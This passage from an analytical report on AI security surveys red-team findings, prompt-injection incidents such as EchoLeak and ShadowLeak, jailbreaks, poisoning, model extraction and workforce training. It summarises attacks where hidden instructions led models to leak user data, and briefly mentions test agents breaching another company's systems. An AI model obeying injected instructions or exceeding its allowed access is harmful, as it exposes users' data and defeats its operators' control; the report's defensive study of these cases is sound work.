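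They also reviewed eight published cases, mostly from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They judged that better design outside the model could have dealt with most of the cases. One exception was Cylance, an antivirus product that researchers fooled by adding text from its list of safe programs to malicious files. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, so secrecy offered little protection and the model itself had to become more robust.

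However, the review left out attacks that people had carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Such cases are some of the best evidence that learned behaviour is a weakness in its own right. Two of the paper's other judgements now look doubtful. It rates poisoning as unrealistic for most companies, although Carlini and colleagues had found cheap ways to do it. It also questions why anyone would copy a model instead of building one, but Anthropic's accusations of large-scale distillation, if true, show that some developers do see a reason to.

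### What Microsoft's testers learned

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's AI red team tested over 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers wrote the malicious instructions on an image.

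In another operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions an application had. They then hid instructions in content the model would read, which made it write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent out users' private data. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand, but they had to understand both the model and the software around it.

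A third attack exploited a video-processing service's old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, rather than the model's behaviour. A malicious video file could make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders couldn't reach. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

The paper fits the whole-system position best, although people often cite its advice that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system" as evidence that conventional security is enough. Four of its five case studies concern what a model generates, and only the FFmpeg case is an ordinary software flaw. Two of those four don't involve an attacker. One tests how a chatbot responds to a distressed user, and the other looks for gender bias in generated pictures.

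The paper's evidence is also limited because it comes from Microsoft's own tests of AI products rather than from attacks by outsiders, and it covers only operations its authors selected. The paper gives no success rates and doesn't report how many operations depended on a weakness in a model. Testers with limited time have good reason to try simple methods first, so the success of those methods doesn't show how often a more sophisticated attack would have worked.

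### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

Incidents since then can be sorted by how the attacker got in and what would have stopped it. The six cases below are not a representative sample, but all have detailed public accounts, mostly from the companies involved or the researchers who found the flaws. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and model extraction as techniques, while its older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary software and networks.

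| Case | Entry point | Technique | Expertise most likely to have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time Bandit" in ChatGPT-4o, January 2025 | An ordinary chat | Jailbreak | Machine learning, to train and test the model's refusals |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, February 2025 | A public model repository | Code in a pickle file | Conventional, to require a safer file format |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An outsider's email | Indirect prompt injection | Both, to foresee that the model might obey the email and to close the route out |
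| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, 2025 | A connected Gmail account | Indirect prompt injection | Both, for the same reasons |
| Copying of Claude attributed to Alibaba, 2026 | Thousands of customer accounts | Model extraction | Mainly conventional, to link the accounts; machine learning, to recognise the prompts |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | An internal software repository | Unknown software flaws | Mainly conventional, to isolate the tests; machine learning, to anticipate the agents' behaviour |

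Conventional security expertise and machine learning expertise would each have helped in five of the six cases, but those totals depend on which cases were chosen. Adding more jailbreaks would raise the count for machine learning, and adding thefts of passwords from AI companies would raise the count for conventional security.

Filling in the last column also requires judgement. A web engineer could have blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out without knowing anything about embeddings. But before anyone demonstrated the attack, the engineer would have needed a reason to think an email could make Copilot use that route. EchoLeak supports the software position if cases are classified by the repair, but the specialists' position if they are classified by the knowledge needed to foresee the problem.

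Time Bandit, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the three cases that depend most on how a model responds to text, became known through researchers rather than reported losses. The copying of Claude and the breach of Hugging Face involved real targets and depended more on accounts and software. This may mean that attackers prefer conventional methods, or that victims notice them more often.

### What the record misses

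Suppose attackers succeed 100 times against a company, 50 times with stolen passwords and 50 times by manipulating its models. If the company detects 60% of the password attacks and 10% of the attacks on models, it will record 30 password attacks and 5 attacks on models. Conventional attacks will then make up 86% of the attacks it records, although they were only 50% of those that succeeded.

Attacks that fool a model may go unnoticed or unreported more often than conventional intrusions. An intruder who logs in from an unfamiliar country or copies a database leaves traces that security software is designed to detect. When someone fools a fraud detector, the log shows an approved payment like any other, and the company may later write off the loss as fraud without asking why the model missed it. Privacy laws also often require companies to report leaks of personal data, while few rules require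 them to report a model's bad decision.

Academic research is biased in the other direction. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) counts more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, yet reports that almost 90% of surveyed organisations weren't equipped to protect their models. Papers have to offer something new, which a simple trick like stretching a logo doesn't. In slides on attack research, Carlini (2021) says he cares less about whether a defence is robust than about whether researchers learn something from it. That is a reasonable goal for science, but it means the number of papers about an attack is a poor guide to how often anyone uses it.

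Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money and none measured the human effort involved, though both would matter to a criminal choosing between a stolen password and an adversarial example.

### Why attack and defence take different skills

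An attack that is easy to carry out can still be hard to prevent. Microsoft's testers needed no special training to put text on a picture. An attacker needs only one such picture to work, so the model's developers have to defend against pictures nobody has made yet. To stop the model from obeying the text, they have to train it on many examples, check that it still reads harmless signs and documents, and test it against people who know about the change.

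In the FFmpeg attack, by contrast, the attacker had to know how the old version handled a particular kind of playlist file and how to build one that reached internal systems. The defenders only had to install an update and cut off the tool's network access, neither of which required understanding the attack in detail.

A simple attack may therefore have a simple defence, or defenders may need specialists to stop it. The phishing gangs who stretched logos needed no machine learning. The detector's owner could retrain it on stretched logos, which does take machine learning, but might get more protection from a browser that refuses to fill in a saved password on an unfamiliar site. A company should choose between these options on cost and reliability, and it needs someone who knows enough about both to compare them.

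### Data that would settle the question

Grosse and colleagues note that published incident reports leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application, which prevents a proper study of what attackers wanted. *From practical machine learning security to incident reporting* (Grosse, 2025) has since proposed a framework for reporting AI security incidents.

A useful report of an attack would describe every step from the attacker's entry to the loss, including whether the attack would have failed if the model had behaved as its owner intended. It would also record who noticed the problem and how long that took. After a repair, someone should test it against new variants of the attack and add the results. Reports of failed attacks are also useful because they show which controls worked.

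Researchers could then compare companies that run similar AI products. If those with good conventional security but no machine learning specialists lost about as little as those with both, that would suggest AI systems can be secured like ordinary software. If the companies without specialists kept suffering losses through their models, and their repairs kept failing, the case for specialists would be much stronger. If the whole-system position is right, companies with both skills will do best, especially if their security and machine learning staff work together. The comparison would have to account for companies hiring specialists because they already face more attacks, which could make the specialists look useless or even harmful.

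Even complete reports would cover only the attacks that someone noticed. To estimate the rest, companies would have to check random samples of their models' decisions, including those with high confidence scores. The phishing study could have done this by examining a few thousand pages that the detector had classified as safe with high confidence.

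## Who does this work, what do they know, and how do they learn it?

A company needs someone who can recognise phishing and someone who can work out why a model missed it to check a few thousand pages that a phishing detector confidently classified as safe. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers repeatedly found that people who worked with machine learning knew little about attacks on it. More recent evidence comes mostly from job advertisements and companies that sell training.

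### Studies from 2020 to 2023

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, summarise four earlier studies. In one, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found practitioners poorly equipped to protect machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) found that few of the 72 practitioners they studied were aware of threats to security and privacy. Developers put functionality first and treated security as a side issue.

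The following year, Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies that used machine learning. Some practitioners considered attacks on models important, while others hadn't heard of them or weren't worried. Many also confused these attacks with ordinary security threats, which can lead a company to choose the wrong defence. For example, stronger passwords would keep intruders away from an email provider's training data, but they wouldn't stop a spammer from mislabelling messages in his own accounts.

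Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for a 2023 paper, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, and found that lack of exposure to adversarial machine learning and its tools was a major obstacle. All four studies came out before companies widely used agents, so they are a poor guide to what practitioners know in 2026.

### A survey of twelve professionals

Kakkad and colleagues studied whether people's backgrounds affect how much they worry about attacks on models. They recruited 12 professionals through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. The paper's data don't support its conclusion that people with a background in security were more likely to think about the security of machine learning, and that a background in machine learning made no difference. If that conclusion were true, a company might do better to look for AI security staff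 among its security engineers.

The table shows how relevant the participants thought security was to machine learning. This isn't quite the same as being worried about attacks.

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| No education in security | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The people with an education in security were actually less likely to choose "extremely relevant". Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether the two groups differed by more than chance. If education made no difference, the seven people who had it would be like a random selection from the 12. There are C(12, 7) = 792 possible selections, and the number that produce exactly this table is

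C(4, 1) × C(7, 6) × C(1, 0) = 28

The probability of this table is therefore 28/792, or about 0.035. Kakkad and colleagues stop there and treat the result as significant because it is below 0.05. But Fisher's test asks how often chance would produce this table or any other that is at least as unlikely. Three other tables qualify, and they account for 1, 7 and 21 selections. The correct p-value is

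(28 + 1 + 7 + 21) / 792 ≈ 0.072

When many tables are possible, each one is improbable, so the probability of the observed table can be far below the p-value. The observed table for years of security experience has a probability of about 0.012, but the correct p-value is about 0.80. Kakkad and colleagues also give 0.001 for education in privacy, but their own formula gives 0.18, and the correct p-value is about 0.73.

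Kakkad and colleagues describe education in machine learning as unrelated to concern, but the correct p-value is about 0.07, almost the same as for education in security. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that security staff worry more about attacks on models than machine learning engineers do. Twelve people would be too few to settle the question even with correct calculations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't generalise to the industry.

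The survey is more useful for what participants described directly. Five of the 12 had come across a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. Seven kept up with threats to machine learning, most often through social media. When asked how companies should protect their models, some suggested hiring people to attack the models, and many wanted technical training for machine learning engineers.

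### AI security in the NICE Framework

Employers and colleges can use the NICE Framework, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity work, to decide what staff and students should know. In December 2025 it contained 2,148 short statements, each describing a task, a piece of knowledge or a skill. The SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff, reported in *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) that 56% of surveyed organisations used the NICE Framework or a similar catalogue, the ECSF, to define jobs.

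NIST groups the statements into work roles and competency areas. A work role lists the tasks in a job and the knowledge and skills they require. A competency area covers the knowledge and skills for one subject, without tasks. AI Security is a competency area, so it doesn't describe a job. Prebil (2024), in *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework*, explains that such areas apply across roles, for example in systems testing, research or privacy compliance. CISA adds that people can use them on their own, for instance to plan a career or find gaps in their knowledge.

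The AI Security area had only a title and a description until NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and 7 of the skill statements for this release, and took the other 52 from the existing catalogue.

The 42% of AI security statements counted as new are only new to the catalogue, so the figures don't show that 42% of AI security is new and 58% is ordinary cybersecurity. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, included 35 newly written statements for two other areas, cryptography and DevSecOps (building security into software development and operations). Cryptography is far older than the catalogue, so its new statements evidently filled gaps in the list. Some of the new statements on AI security may also describe general knowledge that the catalogue lacked.

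An existing statement can be just as important for AI. The catalogue already includes "evaluating supplier trustworthiness", a skill that someone choosing a pretrained model needs as much as someone buying a router. The count also depends on editing. In the December release, NIST replaced three other statements with the supplier statement because they meant much the same thing. The count also gives a statement that takes an afternoon to learn the same weight as one that takes years.

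The AI Security area has 3.5 knowledge statements for every skill statement, compared with about 1.2 in the whole catalogue. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes the area as a "broad, basic set" of statements, which fits this ratio. The set is better suited to an introductory course than to a job description for someone who will test a classifier.

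#### A broader definition

NIST also changed the definition of AI Security. The previous version, which CISA reproduces, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it where people use it, and reducing the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. Under the new version, learners should be able to understand AI systems and use them securely in a way that "maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks".

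An analyst who summarises security alerts with a chatbot and is careful never to paste in customers' passwords fits the new definition fairly well, though she wouldn't have met the old one. She may still not know how to attack or protect a chatbot, so an employer who advertises for "AI Security" competence should specify which statements matter for the job.

NIST plans to cover more specialised work by adding AI-related statements to work roles. It distinguishes "Security of AI" from "Security through AI". Neither the December nor the April release added a work role for AI security, and the only new role in April was for managing supply chain risks.

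The Department of Defense has its own catalogue, which NIST used as a source. One of its knowledge statements covers "AI security risks, threats, and vulnerabilities and potential risk mitigation solutions". It is core for at least three roles, including one that supports users of AI systems and one that leads an organisation's planning for AI. The statement doesn't specify how much people in these roles need to know. They need to know that prompt injection exists, but probably not how to design an adaptive attack.

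### Ten roles and four new titles

The SANS Institute (2026) describes ten AI security roles in a guide published in September, after screening 10,643 job postings. It says most of the AI security job market "does not look like a new job". The roles fall into three groups:

- Employers advertise four under their own titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI security architect, and AI governance and security risk lead.
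- Five are existing security jobs with added AI duties.
- One is work that employers need but haven't given a title.

SANS says it read each advertisement from the employers it names, which is more reliable than counting search results. But it has a commercial interest in the conclusions, because the guide matches every role to one of its courses and certificates. The guide describes most roles as extensions of current jobs, which is convenient for a company that sells courses to people who hold those jobs. That description could still be correct, since a penetration tester whose clients start to use chatbots will have to test them, whatever the job title.

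SANS's estimates of the number of AI security jobs vary widely. In March, its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, reported more than 2,500 active postings for AI/ML security engineers on job platforms. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports that SANS found "thousands" of AI security positions in a review of UK vacancies on LinkedIn. But *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reports that SANS's new tracker shows employers looking for "hundreds" of specialists.

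The number may have fallen since March, but the difference probably has more to do with how the jobs were counted. Searches on job platforms can return several copies of one advertisement and jobs that only mention the search terms. If the tracker's "hundreds" came from the 10,643 postings screened, AI security jobs made up about 2% to 9% of them.

Counting titles has the opposite problem, because it misses people who do AI security work under other titles, such as a cloud security engineer whose bank asks them to protect a loan model. In the SANS survey of 947 people, most of them security leaders, 34% of organisations that were adding roles said they had filled positions for AI/ML security specialists. An organisation that gave the same work to existing staff would have had no new position to report.

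### Using AI or securing it

Suppose three companies advertise for a security analyst with "AI skills". The first wants someone to summarise alerts with a chatbot, the second to check the chatbot's summaries, and the third to attack the chatbot to find its weaknesses. Only the third is hiring for AI security in the sense of protecting a model, but most statistics count all three.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) describes an analysis by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group founded by the technology company Cisco. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, compared with 14.2% a year earlier. Five skills came up repeatedly:

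- Python
- prompt and context engineering
- AI security
- agent orchestration, which means coordinating several agents
- machine learning operations.

AI security is only one of the five. Most of the changes the report describes concern analysts who supervise AI tools and check their output. One exception is the AI forensics expert, who uses an AI system's training data and prompt history to investigate why it failed or caused harm. Postings for digital forensics analysts grew by 453% but are still few.

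The number of jobs these shares represent depends on total cybersecurity postings, and sources disagree about whether that total is rising or falling. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But The Indian Express' *One job that is growing in the AI era?* cites figures from the job site Glassdoor showing that postings rose 11% in the first quarter. The two sets of figures cover different periods and websites. Even if total postings fell by 26.4%, the number in which employers ask for AI skills would rise by about 47% if their share doubled.

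That increase wouldn't show how many companies want their models protected. The Indian Express attributes much of the recent hiring to AI-written code, which can contain new flaws, and to models that are good at finding flaws. Both create more vulnerability management work, even for employers that don't run their own models.

In its 2025 workforce study, ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff, asked separately about using AI for security and securing AI itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hiring for the AI Era* reports that 42% of respondents named using AI to detect and respond to threats as a key skill, making it the most common choice. Defending models from attack came next at 35%, followed by securing AI integrations in cloud and edge systems at 31%. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so the last two figures can't be added to get the share who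 named either skill.

These are opinions about what the profession needs, and a hiring manager may want something else. Social Cyber Institute's *AI Impacts on Cyber Security Workforces in the US, UK and Australia* (2026), a draft paper, says that even the best surveys mostly measure attitudes to adopting AI and its effect on productivity. They don't separate subfields such as adversarial machine learning and generative AI, or record how much training people have had. The paper does report that the number of businesses operating in the UK that sell protection for AI systems rose from 66 in early 2025 to 111 in 2026. This shows that the market is growing, but not how many of those firms' employees can attack or train a model.

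A more useful survey would record, for each job advertisement, whether the employee must protect a model, whether they must test or change its behaviour, and whether they need only secure the software around it. It could then count employers who want someone to restrict a mail assistant's permissions separately from those who want someone to harden a classifier.

### What courses and exams test

Training companies have started to offer practical exams in attacking AI systems. In June, OffSec (2026), best known for its OSCP penetration testing certificate, announced an exam in which candidates spend 24 hours on a simulated attack. The course covers agents and groups of agents, systems that retrieve documents for a model to read, embedding models and supply-chain attacks. Its labs combine AI systems with conventional infrastructure, so they are more like the attacks Microsoft's testers described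 than an exercise on an isolated classifier.

Passing such an exam should be good evidence that someone can break into the kinds of system it contains. OffSec's description concentrates on attacking, so a pass is weaker evidence that they can repair a model or tell whether another company's defence works. The exam is also meant for people already experienced in security, so a machine learning engineer would have much more to learn first.

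College courses can cover a wider range of work. Harper College's draft material for cybersecurity courses (2024) covers both attack and defence, including adversarial examples, measures of robustness, threat modelling, incident response and the forensics of AI systems. How much a graduate can do will depend on the assessment, since a student could define "adversarial example" in a written test without ever having made one.

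Kakkad and colleagues tested another format, the capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants solve a security puzzle to reveal hidden text called a flag. They built two exercises and gave 15 students 15 minutes for each. In the first, students typed sentences into a small classifier until it was at least 80% confident about each of six test cases. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so it would confuse one kind of cookie with another.

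Twelve students solved the first exercise, which taught them how a model learns from new data. None solved the second, the only one that required an attack, so nobody showed that they could poison a model. Even so, 53% thought 15 minutes was enough for the second exercise. Those who wanted longer suggested an average of 30 minutes.

The questionnaires given before and after the exercise measured students' attitudes. Afterwards, more students agreed that machine learning and security are connected and that capture-the-flag exercises are a good way to learn about machine learning, but slightly fewer strongly agreed that the exercises are good for learning security. The students were already "security or CTF enthusiasts", so the results may not apply to anyone else. It would have been more informative to give them a new poisoning problem a month later and count how many solved it.

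### Teaching people to doubt a result

Someone who evaluates defences has to recognise when an attack failed because it was badly designed, which is hard to teach through exercises that end when the attack succeeds. *AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning platform that teaches a simple version of this idea to pupils in US grades 6 to 8. Pupils fool an image classifier, add a defence to it, and then face a new attack designed to get around that defence.

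Yocam and colleagues also ran an experiment that would work well in a course for adults. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it with one step of the fast gradient sign method, then with ten steps of projected gradient descent. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, the classifier labelled 19.7% of pictures correctly under the first attack and 8.1% under the second. A student who ran only the first attack would report more than twice the classifier's accuracy under the second.

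An exam could go further by giving candidates a classifier that rounds its inputs and has a reported accuracy of 90% under attack. Candidates who ran the same standard program would probably get the same figure. To pass, they would have to notice that the rounding had removed the gradient, then design an attack that avoided the problem. Other candidates should get a defence that is strong, because otherwise everyone could pass by assuming that the defence is broken.

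### Whether training improves performance

Employers rely heavily on certificates. In the SANS survey, 64% of organisations used them to confirm staff's skills, while 49% used assessments when hiring. SANS sells certificates, and the figures don't measure how well certified people do the work. Kam Karaji, director of cybersecurity and risk management at the NFL, told Infosecurity Magazine that he doesn't require AI certificates because they are too new. He prefers to ask candidates where AI works, where it fails and where it creates new openings for attackers.

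A simple comparison of certified and uncertified staff could overstate how much the course helped, because people who choose to sit a 24-hour exam may already be better testers. If certified testers found eight of ten planted flaws in a chatbot and the others found five, the course, that earlier difference in skill, or both could explain the gap.

A company with many testers could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of them to take the course first. It would then give everyone the same unfamiliar system to assess. If 50% of untrained testers would pass and the course raises this to 70%, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement is about

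(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

Few companies have 180 people to spare, so several would have to cooperate. OffSec's announcement describes what its course teaches but gives no results on how people perform after training. Kakkad and colleagues didn't measure this either.

Lack of time is a more immediate problem for many employers. In the SANS survey, 60% of organisations named workload as the greatest barrier to training. Only 38% provided comprehensive AI security training, although 54% had policies on governing AI.

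Staff may also get fewer chances to learn on the job. Junior analysts have traditionally learned how systems behave by sorting alerts and writing reports, and companies increasingly use AI for both. According to the AI Workforce Consortium, postings with senior titles grew by 65.0% in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. If employers mainly want people with experience, and exams such as OffSec's assume it too, beginners will need another way to gain that experience.

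### Who has further to go

Most available training teaches AI to people who know security. SANS and OffSec already have many customers in security, so they would probably design their courses this way even if machine learning engineers could learn security faster than security people learn AI.

None of the surveys or exercises described here compares the two routes, so the claim that security staff learn machine learning faster than machine learning engineers learn security remains untested. Security staff may have an advantage because they are used to looking for the one case a designer overlooked, while engineers may be used to judging a model by its average accuracy. But engineers already know how to train a model and check whether a change has made it worse, which could take a security analyst without much mathematics a long time to learn.

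The knowledge needed probably also depends on the job. A security engineer who has spent years managing permissions could restrict a mail assistant's access after learning fairly little about language models. To test a hardened image classifier, the same engineer would need optimisation, statistics and practice in training models. A machine learning researcher could start testing the classifier almost immediately, but might store its weights on an unprotected laptop.

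To compare the two groups fairly, researchers would therefore give both the same two tasks, such as finding a hidden weakness in a defence and securing the pipeline that trains the model. They would record how long each person took to reach a fixed standard on both. They would have to test everyone beforehand, because a security engineer who volunteers for a machine learning course may already write Python and know some statistics. They would also have to count the people who dropped out, since a route could look fast only because the slowest learners had left.
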